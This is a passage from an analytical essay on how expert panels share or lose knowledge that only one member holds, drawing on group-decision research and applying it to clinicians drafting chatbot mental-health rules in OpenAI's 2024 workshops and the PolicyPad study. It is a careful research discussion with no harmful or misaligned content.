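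Myers suggests that conflicting interests may reduce the common-knowledge effect, but the experiments can't show this because every group had conflicting interests. The student task also made the unshared fact easy to find. The other members' sheets mentioned it as something not yet known and explained how much it would be worth, so those members knew what to ask about.

Outright rivalry harms group decisions. Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, asked groups of three to work out who had caused a road accident. Some groups cooperated, while in others each member tried to be the first to give the best answer. All three members named the right person in 93% of the cooperating groups and 33% of the competing ones. A second experiment gave similar results (85% and 22%). Rivals kept more of their unshared facts to themselves, which the second experiment linked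 to mistrust, but the difference in success depended more on how often members ruled out a suspect whom one of them had initially favoured.

Toma and Butera told participants which facts on their sheets nobody else had. In the first experiment, groups mentioned about 76% of their unshared facts and only 43% of their shared ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. People may be quite willing to contribute what only they know once they know which facts those are.

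### How a policy panel compares

A developer can get real disagreement by choosing experts from different schools of thought, like the three psychiatrists who graded chatbot replies from incompatible starting points. Clinicians with similar training might agree on a warm reply within minutes. Based on this evidence, such quick agreement should worry the developer more than an argument would.

Few questions about a chatbot's behaviour have a provable answer, and it would be misleading to tell a panel otherwise. But the panel can check some of the claims behind a rule, for example by looking up whether a helpline has closed or what research has found about relatives who keep reassuring a patient. It makes sense for the panel to settle these claims separately, before members argue about how much discomfort a chatbot should leave a user in.

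Experts on a panel probably have milder conflicts of interest than the rivals in Toma and Butera's study, since they all want a policy that keeps users safe. But they may well be strangers, and in a one-hour meeting they have little time to do more than add up their opinions.

The harder problem is that experts arrive with opinions. A psychiatrist with 20 years' experience will already have a view on reassurance before she hears all the facts. But she may not yet have a view on the exact wording of a rule, so it still makes sense to collect the panel's facts before asking which draft anyone prefers.

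## Physicians diagnosing in teams: the effect of rank and recognised expertise

Most participants in the studies so far were students who had learned their facts minutes before the meeting. Doctors are a better test of what professionals do, because they discuss cases as part of their job and know that one detail can overturn a diagnosis.

In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases. The researchers gave some of the information about each patient to all three doctors and divided the rest among them. The teams were more likely to discuss shared than unshared information, and they brought up shared information earlier, as the sampling model predicts. In a second paper with the same main title, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) reported that teams that pooled more unshared information made more accurate diagnoses,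 while pooling more shared information made no difference. This matches what Winquist and Larson found.

In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000) studied teams more like those on a hospital ward. Each of the 24 teams had a resident (a doctor training in a speciality), an intern (a doctor just out of medical school) and a third-year medical student. Before they met, each member watched a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient. Some information appeared in all three versions and some in only one. In half of the cases, the correct diagnosis depended on information from a single version. Teams misdiagnosed these cases significantly more often than the others, and across all the cases they mentioned shared information more often than information only one member had seen.

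Some of these errors may have happened before anyone spoke, because a viewer has to notice a clue before she can mention it. Suppose each viewer has a 70% chance of noticing the crucial clue. If it is on all three tapes, at least one member will notice it 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), but if it is on only one tape, the chance is still 70%. Real panels have this problem too, since one specialist might miss a ritual in a sample conversation that a second would notice.

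*Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review of research on group diagnosis, reports that participants' experience made no significant difference to accuracy in the study with residents, interns and students. The study had only 24 teams, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

So medical training doesn't remove the bias towards shared information. It may reduce the bias, but doctors can't be compared directly with laypeople, who can't diagnose these cases. The researchers also divided the facts arbitrarily, so a doctor couldn't tell from her speciality which facts only she had. Clinicians who write rules for a chatbot, as some did in OpenAI's 2024 workshops, may at least be able to infer from their field what only they know.

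### What team leaders do with a fact

In the 1998 paper, the leaders of the physician teams asked more questions than other members and repeated more shared information throughout the discussion. As it went on, they also became more likely than others to repeat unshared information. Larson and colleagues had already found in the 1996 paper that leaders repeated unshared information at a steadily increasing rate, and they took this as evidence that leaders manage a team's information.

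A chair can therefore bring an overlooked fact back into the discussion. For example, the OCD specialist might say that reassurance can reinforce the disorder, but nobody responds and the panel moves on to the chatbot's tone. Ten minutes later, the chair points out that the panel still hasn't dealt with reassurance. But a chair can just as easily keep the fact from being discussed, without meaning to, by summing up the agreement about warmth and asking for the next scenario.

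Repeating a fact may not be enough, however. When physicians repeated information, shared or unshared, it affected the bias in their diagnoses but not the accuracy. Getting the unshared facts into the discussion did improve accuracy. Questions look more useful for this than reminders, since a chair can only remind members of what somebody has already said.

If shared facts come up first and leaders turn to unshared ones later, a short discussion will contain mostly shared facts. A panel that spends ten minutes on each of six rules may run out of time on every rule before its chair turns to the unshared facts. Nobody has tested this on policy panels, but a chair could reasonably take fewer rules and spend longer on each.

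A chair can also lose a fact in the written record. According to *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Stewart and Stasser found in 1995 that groups' written summaries were more likely to include information widely known beforehand than information only one member had known. A chair who also takes the notes should probably check them with whoever raised each point.

Giving the group a formal procedure is less promising. In the experiment with Dutch board members, Coffeng and colleagues tried two procedures. Some groups drew cards to decide which member would represent which candidate, and others filled in a table rating every candidate on ten competencies. Of the 21 groups that used a procedure and reached a decision, three chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 without a procedure. The difference is too small to suggest that the procedures did harm. But the groups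 that used them took longer and felt they had weighed the pros and cons better, which is worrying if their decisions were no better.

The table resembles the checklist that Lightle and colleagues gave their students. All the student groups succeeded once they could bring their information sheets into the discussion, but the board members had to fill in the table from memory. The cards had a different weakness, because drawing a card assigned someone to speak for a candidate regardless of what that person knew. The member who drew candidate B's card didn't know any more about B than the others did.

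### Who speaks and who is believed

*Effects of status on the exchange of information in team decision-making* (2000) analysed the meetings of a real team drawn from several organisations and found that members who were managers in their own organisations contributed ideas and opinions at higher rates than the other members.

In the sampling model, a member's rank affects p, the chance that they mention a fact they know. Suppose that p is 0.4 for a professor and 0.2 for a junior therapist. If both know a fact, it has a 52% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), and the chance would still be 40% if the therapist said nothing. If only the therapist knows it, the chance is 20%.

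A resident usually knows more medicine than a student, so a group that can't check a claim has some reason to trust the person with more training. But seniority is little help with an unshared fact, because even a very good resident can't know what the patient said only on the student's tape.

The way people speak also affects whether others believe them. Loyd, Whitson and Thomas-Hunt, in *Expertise in your midst*, had high-status and low-status experts present their knowledge in either a powerful or a powerless style. When their style matched their status, experts had more influence, and listeners liked them more and had more confidence in them. A forceful warning from a low-status expert might therefore count against her, but a tentative one is easy to ignore. The researchers advise such experts to make sure listeners know about their expertise before speaking forcefully. A chair can help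 by introducing the junior therapist as the panel's OCD specialist at the start.

Phlegar, del Rosario, Dumitru and West (2026) found no clear effect of status on group decisions. In their experiment, which Silicon Canals describes in detail, 370 teams of three chose one of four applicants for a pilot's job. Everyone's notes made the best applicant look like the weakest, but one member of each team also received information showing that this applicant was clearly the best. The researchers had given participants a fake test of personal insight and told them they had scored in either the 40th or the 80th percentile. Teams chose correctly 23.5% of the time when the high scorer had the extra information and 16.0% of the time when the low scorer had it. This difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a substantial advantage for high scorers.

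The status cues in this experiment were very weak. Participants typed to strangers for ten minutes, and the only sign of rank was a percentile from a test they had just taken. A consultant psychiatrist on a panel, by contrast, has a title, a reputation and perhaps a say in a colleague's next job. Some panel methods hide members' names to reduce this kind of influence.

### Newcomers and people who know each other

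Phlegar and colleagues found a clearer effect of being new to a team. Two members of each team spent five minutes chatting about what makes a good pilot, while the third watched a nature video. Then all three discussed the applicants. When one of the original pair had the crucial information, 28.7% of teams chose the best applicant, compared with 15% when the newcomer had it.

This is closer to the OCD specialist's situation than most hidden profiles are, because one person had all the information needed to find the right answer. In a pilot test, 75% of people with the full information picked the best applicant. If the same was true in the teams, and no team chose him unless its informed member did, then most informed members who saw the answer failed to convince their two teammates. Those from the original pair would have succeeded about 38% of the time (28.7 / 75), and newcomers about 20%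 of the time.

The newcomer was always alone against a pair, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being new from that of being outnumbered. The researchers also did not register their predictions in advance. Still, developers could easily create the same situation by adding a specialist to a panel that has already met twice.

*Group Composition and Decision Making* reports a more favourable result for mixed groups. In its murder mystery, two acquaintances and a stranger did well when the clues were split. This may be because every member had several clues that nobody else knew, so even the acquaintances had something new to tell each other. In the pilot task, the pair had nothing to add and could settle comfortably on the wrong applicant.

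Outsiders may be more willing to share what only they know. In an experiment with groups whose members had different functions, socially isolated members put more emphasis on their unique knowledge than well-connected members did. Others thought better of them for it, whereas well-connected members who did the same lost some standing. Silicon Canals describes a 2009 experiment in which groups joined by someone from outside their social group made better decisions than groups joined by one of their own, though the improvement did not come from the newcomers' ideas.

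Coffeng and colleagues point out that earlier research has also linked familiarity to less sharing of information, so it is hard to say whether developers should recruit colleagues or strangers. A sensible compromise would be to have all panel members meet for the first time together, so that no two start out knowing each other better than the rest.

### Knowing who is expert in what

Identifying the expert helps, but mainly because the expert then says more. In *The Impact of Experts on Information Sharing During Group Discussion*, Franz and Larson (2002) compared groups that had an identified expert, an unidentified expert, or no expert. Half of the groups had to find a correct answer and the other half had to give an opinion. Experts contributed more information than other members, and identifying them increased the difference. Franz and Larson also expected experts to draw more information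 out of the other members, but found no evidence of this.

This suggests that each member needs a recognised speciality. If a panel has one prominent psychiatrist and several people with no defined role, labelling the psychiatrist an expert will bring out more of what the psychiatrist knows but may do nothing for the others. In the experiment with isolated members, though, people whom the group saw as experts emphasised other members' unshared knowledge more than non-experts did, but did not give more emphasis to their own. An expert may therefore be good at picking up a colleague's point but not at drawing it out.

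It may not be enough for only some members to know who the expert is. Researchers writing on Social Science Space suspect that a group's discussion might shift suddenly once a majority of its members know. They point out that new groups, and groups whose membership changes, are especially likely to lack this knowledge. An expert panel that meets once is a new group. In a few minutes, a developer could prepare a sheet listing each member's speciality for everyone to read before the meeting.

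Recognising the expert can cause trouble if someone else makes the decision. In *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024), people who knew that decision power didn't match performance considered the arrangement less fair and expected less success. The same mismatch could arise on a policy panel, where the developer has the last word and may know the least about OCD.

Yet research described by the National Communication Association suggests that groups with one decision-maker and several advisers may focus more on unshared information than groups that have to agree. The association's explanations are that a new fact can't threaten a consensus if the group doesn't need one, and that an adviser may feel responsible for providing something the others can't. Developers could therefore ask experts for advice rather than a joint rule. The OCD specialist would then have to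 convince only the person writing the policy. But if that person doesn't understand her warning, it may be ignored, and her colleagues' agreement might have been the only way to prevent that.

### Experts who want to look competent

A specialist may also worry about how her colleagues or the public will judge her. Renes and Visser (2024) studied this concern in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, using committees of two that had to approve or reject a risky project. Each member received a private signal that the project was good or bad. The signal was always right for a highly able member and no better than a coin toss for a less able one. Nobody knew which members were highly able, and outside evaluators had to estimate each member's ability.

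Disagreement makes both members look less able in this setting, because two able members would always receive the same signal. If each member is able with probability π, the chance that a given member is able becomes π(1 + π)/(1 + π²) after the two signals match and π/(1 + π) after they conflict. When π is one half, these chances are 60% and 33%.

The evaluators saw the committee's decision but not its members' signals. In theory, a committee that cares only about the project approves it when both signals are good and rejects it otherwise. If the committee approves, evaluators can infer that the signals agreed, which makes each member 60% likely to be able in their eyes. Rejection could follow from either two bad signals or conflicting ones, so that likelihood falls to about 45%. A committee that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to approve a project when its members' signals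 conflict, even though rejecting it would be the better decision.

In the experiment, evaluators thought more highly of committees that approved the project. But committees whose pay depended partly on these assessments made bad approvals no more often than committees whose pay didn't. This is mildly reassuring for expert panels, though it doesn't prove that reputation does no harm, because Renes and Visser saw signs that other influences had led to extra bad approvals among the committees with no reputation at stake.

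The model also assumes that members tell each other the truth in private and keep up appearances only towards outsiders, so it doesn't address whether a specialist keeps quiet for fear of looking foolish in front of her colleagues. It is more relevant to what the developer sees afterwards. A panel may hand over a rule that looks unanimous and leave out the specialist's objection because disagreement would make everyone look less competent.

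Asking members separately how confident they are could reveal some of this. About half of the members made statements that depended on the signals they had received, although in theory members who care about their reputation should make statements from which outsiders learn nothing. Evaluators who saw both the statements and the decision learned considerably more about the members' ability than those who saw only the decision.

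However, making the whole discussion public could backfire. Renes and Visser cite an experiment by Fehrler and Hughes in which transparency discouraged members from exchanging information freely and made them unwilling to change their minds. A developer that wants to publish its experts' reasons might do better to keep the meeting private and let each member approve a written statement afterwards.

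## OpenAI's 2024 workshops with mental health experts

From January to April 2024, nine clinicians met online to help OpenAI decide how its models should answer people who ask about their mental health. Feng and colleagues, who observed the meetings and led some, counted 19 workshops of 60 to 90 minutes over 15 weeks. That is at least 19 hours of discussion, whereas the student groups choosing an airline pilot talked for less than half an hour.

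Four of the nine experts had a PhD in clinical psychology, four had a Doctor of Clinical Psychology degree and one had a master's in clinical psychology. All were based in the United States. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid them. OpenAI invited all nine to every workshop, but scheduling conflicts often kept some away. OpenAI or one of its outside collaborators set each agenda. The facilitator came from OpenAI, the University of Washington research team or another collaborating institution, which Feng and colleagues mention only in their 2024 paper.

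In the earlier weeks, the experts mostly sorted sample user queries into categories. They argued over labels, decided when to combine or separate them, and assigned queries to each. Later they mostly wrote rules, reviewing proposals in a shared spreadsheet, suggesting changes, merging similar rules and voting.

OpenAI also wanted the public to have a say. In *Collective Alignment*, an April 2024 talk, product manager Teddy Lee described a process in which the public chooses the outcomes and values a model should serve, and experts then draft behaviours to match. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) used much the same process with seven mental health experts and about 600 members of the US public. Three of the paper's authors also wrote about the OpenAI workshops, but the paper doesn't state whether the two projects used the same experts or rules. Its results are therefore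 best read as evidence about a very similar process.

### How a policy differs from a hidden profile

In a hidden profile, a fact that only one member knows must help change everyone else's preference. But a policy can contain many rules, so it can include the OCD specialist's exception and still keep the rule about warmth.

Partial success is also more useful to a panel identifying risks than to a group choosing a candidate. A group that brings out half of its unshared facts may still choose the wrong candidate, and then sharing them has not helped. But if nine experts each know of one risk that the others have missed, and the panel hears about four of those risks, it can write four useful rules.

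In other ways, the specialist's position is worse. She has to compete with everyone else for meeting time, and her point may then be lost when the panel's contributions are merged. Rules can contradict each other, so somebody must decide whether warmth or restraint comes first when both apply. She also has no agreed right answer to appeal to.

### Remembering a point and raising it

The sample queries helped the experts remember relevant points. After reading some, one expert wanted the model to ask how severe a user's dark thoughts were, how long they had lasted and who could offer support. Another suggested asking users to rate how safe they felt from 0 to 10. A third added that the model could ask what users could pay for therapy and, if necessary, refer them to a community service.

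This is specific clinical advice, but it isn't clear that any of it was known to only one expert. Most clinicians would probably think to ask about severity and safety. The point about money could more easily have come from one person's experience.

The workshops used individual queries as scenarios, which would not have helped the OCD specialist much, because a single query rarely shows somebody asking again and again. Another expert said that a mistake she saw "over and over" needed to become a rule. Looking for repeated mistakes is a sensible way to find common problems, but it will miss rare ones.

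Sorting questions into categories could also hide her point. The experts who worked with Konya and colleagues saw risk to the user as the key feature, and the researchers settled on three categories: informational, non-urgent and high-risk. A question about catching HIV from a door handle would probably fall into one of the two milder categories, along with many questions for which reassurance is fine.

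If all nine experts attended, each had seven to ten minutes to speak per workshop. Feng and colleagues concluded that groups of about three work best, because they give each member room to contribute and still feel collaborative. The long series of workshops partly made up for the limited speaking time. If a point has a 30% chance of coming up in any one workshop, it has a 66% chance of coming up at least once in three (1 − 0.7³), provided the group returns to the subject.

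### Whether colleagues took the point up

The best evidence that knowledge reached other members is the expert's remark that a colleague had said something that "just never occurred to me". In the 2024 paper by Feng and colleagues, which quotes more of the remark than the later paper does, she says there were times when "I'm adamant that this is this", and then somebody raised the new point. This suggests that a new point could at least get the attention of someone who felt certain, although she doesn't say she changed her mind.

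In a 30-minute interview during the final workshop, all the experts described working together as enjoyable and productive. Their colleagues were apparently present, which would have made it harder to complain. An expert whose suggestion was not taken up in February might also have forgotten it by April.

The later paper reports that experts quickly resolved disagreements and drafted rules with broad consensus. The earlier paper says only that the group resolved "some" disagreements efficiently, such as one over what a user meant by a particular query. Feng and colleagues count this speed as an advantage because it reduces the need to make sense of dissenting views afterwards.

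Such speed may instead be a warning sign, given how poorly like-minded student groups chose their airline pilot. By agreeing on what a user means, a panel could lose the reading that only one expert can see. Most clinicians would take the question about the door handle as a request for facts, while the OCD specialist might recognise a ritual. If the panel settles on a request for facts, it has no reason to discuss her rule.

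Quick agreement may have been genuine, since all nine experts had trained in clinical psychology and probably agreed on a lot before they met. For the same reason, they may have had less unshared knowledge than a more mixed panel would.

### Writing the rule down

The experts spent a lot of time on wording, which left less time to raise new risks. One said that naming the themes for a set of rules was "taking up the bulk of our time", and another wished they had listed what the policy needed without trying to perfect how it should appear. In the talk that OpenAI hosted, Kevin Feng also complained that it was "very easy to go down the rabbit hole" of changing a few words.

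The facilitators thought language models could polish much of the wording later. This would free up time, but some rules depend on the experts' exact choice of words. One rule from Konya and colleagues forbids the model to tell users that a recommendation "will" improve their symptoms, and suggests saying that many people have found it helpful. An editor who didn't know the reason could easily restore the simpler sentence. It would be safer for experts to mark the words that must not change and leave the rest to someone else.

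### Merging, voting and empty seats

Merging is hard to avoid even if a policy has no fixed length, because people have to read and check the rules. Konya and colleagues "refined and compressed" their candidate rules, with the experts' help, into a set of 9 to 27 for each category of query. They wanted sets small enough for experts to evaluate by hand, and they decided for themselves what counted as small. Experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each of the public's objectives, which numbered between 15 and 21 per category. An expert who rated a full set of 27 rules would have made at least 405 judgments.

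The ratings also determined how much each rule counted. A rule's score on an objective was the share of experts who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hurt, and its weight was the average of these scores. If seven experts rate the OCD specialist's rule, and she thinks it will help while the other six expect no effect, it scores 0.14 (1/7). If two of those six instead think it will hurt, it scores −0.14. A rule that only one person understands can therefore survive merging and still count for little. In this case, though, weighting all the rules equally gave almost the same results.

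One of the public's objectives, that the user feel "validated and reassured" and so gain confidence and hope, would have worked directly against her rule. Colleagues who rated the rule against this objective could reasonably conclude that it would hurt. Lee involved the public because clinicians may not be the right people to decide what a chatbot should aim for. But this objective also includes a factual claim, that reassurance leads to confidence, which may be wrong for people with OCD. The experts had a chance to object, because they revised the objectives in a workshop of one to two hours before the public voted on them.

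Neither paper about the OpenAI workshops reports how many votes a rule needed or which rules lost. Konya and colleagues found tentative evidence that first impressions are a poor basis for voting. They asked experts whether they supported each rule, then had them check it against every objective, and finally asked how important it was. They compared these answers with how well the rule helped to tell good replies from bad ones. Initial support had a weak negative correlation with usefulness (−0.17 on average), while importance had a weak positive one (0.29). These correlations are based on only 65 replies and don't prove much, but asking experts to think through a rule's effects before they vote takes little effort.

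Uneven attendance can mean that nobody is there to raise a point only one expert knows. Most experiments don't have this risk, because their groups meet once with everybody present. Feng and colleagues don't give attendance figures. But if each expert came to seven of the nine workshops, independently of the others, and the panel covered a subject only once, a point known to one expert would have a 22% chance of having nobody there to raise it, compared with 1% for a point known to three. The OCD specialist might also need to attend one workshop to propose her rule and another, weeks later, to defend it when the group merges similar ones. At the same attendance rate, her chance of being at both would be only about 60%. Keeping her name and reason beside the rule in the spreadsheet could still protect it in her absence.

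### No model on which to test a rule

For most of the 15 weeks, the experts had no model that followed their draft policy. One of them said a rule can seem good but have "an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The experts had internet access and could have tried some ideas on public chatbots, but the researchers saw nobody do this. The researchers suggest that the experts were too busy with the workshop activities or didn't know how to give a chatbot custom instructions. In the last three workshops, the experts tried early versions of PolicyPad, the drafting software built in response.

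In the published account, one expert said that playing down a user's feelings can be clinically helpful, but that a model would have trouble identifying those cases. The group considered this and therefore wrote a rule against ever doing it, with no exception for when it would help. This may well have been the right decision, but it rested on a guess about what models could do in early 2024, which the group had no way to check. Unless somebody recorded the reason, a developer with a better model wouldn't know that the exception was worth reconsidering.

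A model can apply rules like these once it has them. Konya and colleagues had a language model grade replies against their rules, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with the experts' average ratings of the 65 replies. But this kind of test is poor at detecting missing rules. If none of the replies involved repeated reassurance, a policy without the specialist's rule would score just as well. Even if one did, averaging her low rating with the other experts' ratings would hide it.

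### What became of the rules

In May 2024, a few weeks after the last workshop, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of its public policy. The announcement mentions "inputs from domain experts" without naming any, and none of the 16 rules and default behaviours it lists is specifically about mental health. The February 2025 version had a guideline headed "Support users in mental health discussions", according to the outline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. The workshops may have influenced that guideline, but OpenAI has not traced it or any other published rule to them. The company could also have used the rules in training or in internal guidelines that it doesn't publish.

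*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise in which OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank model replies, turned the results into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and reviewed these internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest, partly because of risks that the participants' rankings couldn't reveal. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI called this a first iteration of an end-to-end process, which makes it less likely that the 2024 rules had already gone all the way from a panel into the Spec.

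The same exercise shows a risk in leaving too much of the rewriting to software. For one conversation, a researcher who read people's reasons noticed a point about indirect suicidal intent that the automated method missed.

OpenAI has since widened its range of advisers. In October 2025, it said that clinicians and researchers from psychiatry, psychology, paediatrics and crisis intervention were helping shape its models' behaviour and policies. A group this varied should have more unshared knowledge than nine clinical psychologists, so more could go unmentioned in discussion.

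### What the recordings could still reveal

Before they met, nobody asked the nine experts to write down the risks they knew of or the rules they wanted, so there is no record of any point an expert never raised.

The researchers recorded and transcribed every workshop. Feng and colleagues analysed the transcripts for six themes, such as how experts used scenarios and how they edited, but none of the themes covers how a suggestion got from the person who made it to the final list of rules. Somebody with access to the transcripts and the spreadsheet could still trace this by listing every suggestion that only one expert made and checking which ones reached the final rules. If 60% did, and the experts had raised only half of what they alone knew, then 30% of what they alone knew would have reached the rules. The transcripts could be used to calculate the share of suggestions that reached the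 rules, but not how much the experts left unsaid.

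## PolicyPad: testing a shared drafting tool with clinicians and lawyers

PolicyPad is open-source software in which a small group drafts a policy and tests it while writing. Feng and colleagues designed it to give experts a model on which to try their rules, which the 2024 workshops mostly lacked. In its third early version, each workshop expert could test the model privately but couldn't easily show the others a bad reply, so many asked for a way to flag or share one.

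### How the tool works

Before a session, the facilitator loads a few scenarios, some general objectives and a short list of quality criteria, such as whether each rule is clearly written. Suppose the three clinicians from the door-handle case use PolicyPad, and one of their scenarios is the frightened man's first question.

1. They draft the policy in a shared document, where everyone sees the others' changes as they type. They can put an unfinished idea in a drafting block, which the group can read but the model ignores.
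2. Each clinician also has a private sidebar for testing. The model receives the draft policy as a system prompt and answers the man's question. The OCD specialist can have it answer again, or continue the conversation by writing more messages as the man. She asks about the door handle four more times, and each time the model tells him he is safe.
3. She adds the longer conversation to the group's collection, links to it in the shared document and flags the last reply. The link then glows orange for everyone.
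4. Any member can "spotlight" the scenario, which opens it inside the document. The group can now discuss the reply and rewrite it together.
5. A second model compares the rewritten reply with the policy and the criteria, and suggests a rule that would lead to replies more like it. The group decides whether to accept the rule.
6. When somebody saves the policy, the first model answers every scenario again under the new rules. The second model marks any criteria that the policy doesn't seem to meet, though the group can overrule it.

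### Features that could help or hurt a lone expert

The private sidebar suits the OCD specialist because she can follow her own concern without taking speaking time from anyone. Feng and colleagues also wanted members to test hard cases away from the group's influence. What she finds may persuade her colleagues more than a remark would, because those who have never encountered the problem can read an example of it. But they would see only five kind and accurate replies, and she would still have to explain why the fifth might do harm.

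She can rewrite a reply to show what she can't easily put into a rule, crossing out "you are safe" and writing what she would tell a patient. Her saved scenario could also protect her rule if a colleague later merges it into a general one about warmth. The model may then start reassuring the man again, and anyone who opens the scenario will see the change.

Other features draw members towards the same material. They all start with the same scenarios, and a spotlight directs everyone's attention to one scenario. Live editing shows which rules colleagues favour before anybody has had time to set out the relevant facts. Student groups that began by stating their preferences rarely solved hidden profiles.

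The quality criteria could help or hinder a group in bringing out what only one member knows. One criterion asked for a clear scope whenever a rule applies in some scenarios but not others, which invites exceptions like hers. Another asked for insights from professional practice. It led three of the four mental health groups to discuss motivational interviewing, a basic counselling technique that helps clients find their own reasons to change, but probably every member already knew about it. One legal group added a criterion that no two rules should conflict. Under such a criterion, an exception for OCD could seem to contradict the rule about warmth.

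### The evaluation

Feng and colleagues recruited 10 experts in mental health and 12 in law, and put them in eight groups of two to four. The mental health experts had worked with clients for 10.5 years on average, and the legal experts for 5.6. Each group used PolicyPad for one task and a simpler editor for another, and had 25 minutes to draft each time. One task covered the model's conversational tone, and the other covered guardrails, or firm limits for safety and legal compliance. The researchers varied which tool groups used first and which task was paired with it.

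The simpler editor had the same shared document and the same model in a sidebar, but no built-in scenarios, spotlights, suggested rules or check against the criteria.

| | PolicyPad | Simpler editor |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written (calculated from the percentages below) | 77 | 55 |
| Rules that annotators judged novel | 40 (51.9%) | 10 (18.2%) |
| Other rules | 37 | 45 |
| Typical rating by another group, for importance and for agreement | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |

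Chance would almost never produce a gap this large if every rule were an independent observation. But each group's rules come from the same few people, and the published totals don't show whether all eight groups improved or a few accounted for most of the gap.

The ratings came from a survey after the sessions, in which each group read a policy by another group in its own field. Raters scored how far the policy addressed important considerations and how far they agreed with it. Neither score differed significantly between the tools. This is a little disappointing, since one might expect experts to rate a policy with four times as many new rules more highly. However, they rated whole policies, and one valuable rule among ten may not change the overall score. Feng and colleagues suspect that the scores were high because professional training gives experts similar priorities. For the same reason,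 these raters might not recognise the value of a rule that only an OCD specialist would think of.

It is also hard to tell which part of PolicyPad made the difference. Its users had five full conversations, while users of the simpler editor could ask for a separate document containing only the opening messages. PolicyPad users also got a 15-minute demonstration with time to try things out, compared with five minutes for the simpler editor. A developer might get part of the benefit from a printed handout with complete conversations and a reminder to draw on professional practice. Nobody has tested this, but the comparison would be easy to run.

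Five of the ten mental health experts had helped design PolicyPad in the earlier workshops. The simpler editor resembled the first version, which the workshop experts had asked the researchers to improve. The paper's first author facilitated every session and followed up on points when the conversation slowed. This kept the facilitation consistent, but the facilitator knew which tool each group was using and could have unintentionally drawn out more ideas from the PolicyPad groups.

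### New to developers, but not necessarily to colleagues

To decide which rules were novel, the researchers compared each one with OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. They first used a language model to classify each rule three times, with a different definition of novelty each time. Two annotators from the research team then made the final decision, reviewing only the rules classified as novel all three times.

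The annotators' initial agreement was 0.41 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each annotator had called half of the rules novel, they would have agreed on about 70% of the rules. They mostly differed over what "novel" meant. They settled all but two cases by discussion and counted those two rules as not novel.

Random mistakes by the annotators would tend to hide a difference between the tools, so their low agreement doesn't explain the result. Bias could explain it if the annotators were more generous to rules written with PolicyPad. Feng and colleagues don't say whether the annotators knew which tool had produced each rule.

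A bigger problem for the question of unshared knowledge is that a rule can be missing from every published policy even though every expert in the room knows it. Several of the novel rules seem to be of this kind. Three groups, one in mental health and two in law, told the model to disclose early that the conversation is not fully confidential. Two legal groups wanted it to find out basic details of a case before giving full help, and one specifically required the user's jurisdiction. Lawyers routinely ask about jurisdiction, so one lawyer would hardly need to tell another to do so.

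One mental health group wanted the model to ask how long a problem had lasted and how distressing it was. An expert in the 2024 workshops had already suggested much the same to colleagues, but the annotators could still count the rule as new if no published policy included it.

The opposite can happen too. An annotator might wrongly decide that the OCD specialist's rule isn't new, because OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 told models to avoid "unrealistic reassurances" in conversations about mental health. Her point is that repeating even a true statement can do harm, such as telling the man that he can't catch HIV from a door handle. That reassurance is realistic, so the Spec's wording doesn't cover it.

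The experts wrote 40 novel rules with PolicyPad and ten with the simpler editor, but PolicyPad may not have brought out any more unshared knowledge. All ten of the simpler editor's rules could have come from knowledge that only one member had, while only ten of PolicyPad's did and any colleague could have written the other 30. The true split could equally favour PolicyPad, and finding out would require a list of what each expert knew before the session.

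The study still shows that small groups of experts can quickly write rules that developers haven't published. One mental health group wanted the model to give crisis hotlines "without much additional text". In the October 2025 Model Spec, the recommended reply to a user at risk of suicide opened with several sentences of sympathy before giving any number. The clinicians' rule conflicts with that approach, and OpenAI could test which version people in crisis find easier to use.

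Another rule comes close to addressing the OCD specialist's concern. The model may offer empathy and reassurance but must defer to a human therapist at signs of certain treatments, including exposure and response prevention for OCD. If this means signs that a user needs the treatment, the model should refer the frightened man to a therapist once it recognises his problem. If it means that somebody has to mention the treatment, the model could keep reassuring him indefinitely. The group evidently knew how therapists treat OCD, yet it wrote the rule as if a model could safely offer reassurance.

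### Rules suggested by a model

PolicyPad suggested rules after the groups edited a reply, and the groups accepted all of them. The simpler editor did not suggest rules this way, so these suggestions could account for part of PolicyPad's lead. Feng and colleagues do not report how many rules the software suggested or whether the accepted ones counted towards the novel rules.

Suggestions alone probably don't explain why PolicyPad had a higher share of novel rules than the simpler editor. PolicyPad's total was 77 rules, 40 of them novel. By a rough calculation, about 32 of those 40 would have to be suggestions for removing them to lower the share to the simpler editor's 18.2%. That would be four novel suggestions per group in 25 minutes, which seems unlikely. But suggestions may have had an indirect effect. One group started slowly and wrote much faster once suggestions gave it ideas, and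 an expert in another group liked them even when they "weren't necessarily dead on".

A rule the software suggests can still be the expert's own contribution. If a lawyer deletes a confident prediction from a reply and the software turns the deletion into a rule, the software has put the lawyer's judgment into words. Earlier tools worked similarly. ConstitutionMaker, for example, turns a user's written criticism of a reply into a principle for later replies.

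The software has to guess the reason for an edit, and it may guess wrong. Suppose the OCD specialist changes the model's fifth reply to the man so that it no longer promises he is safe. The software could suggest a rule that the model should avoid promising safety. That rule would also stop the model from giving a clear answer to someone who asks once, and it leaves out repetition, which was the reason for her edit. Because the rule sounds sensible, a group that accepts every suggestion might not notice these problems. It would be safer for the person who made the edit to write down the reason before the suggestion appears, and then check whether the rule matches it.

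Members also rarely challenged each other. Feng and colleagues think they may have wanted to seem diplomatic, especially with new collaborators, although half the groups included people who already knew each other. Some groups did debate larger questions, such as whether a model should act like a therapist, and lawyers questioned whether their professional rules should apply to AI.

Politeness may help the specialist get her rule into the document, because nobody deletes it. But it also means nobody asks her how strong the evidence is or whether the rule should cover people without OCD. Such questions are the main protection against a mistake in something only she knows.

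### The comparison documents have changed

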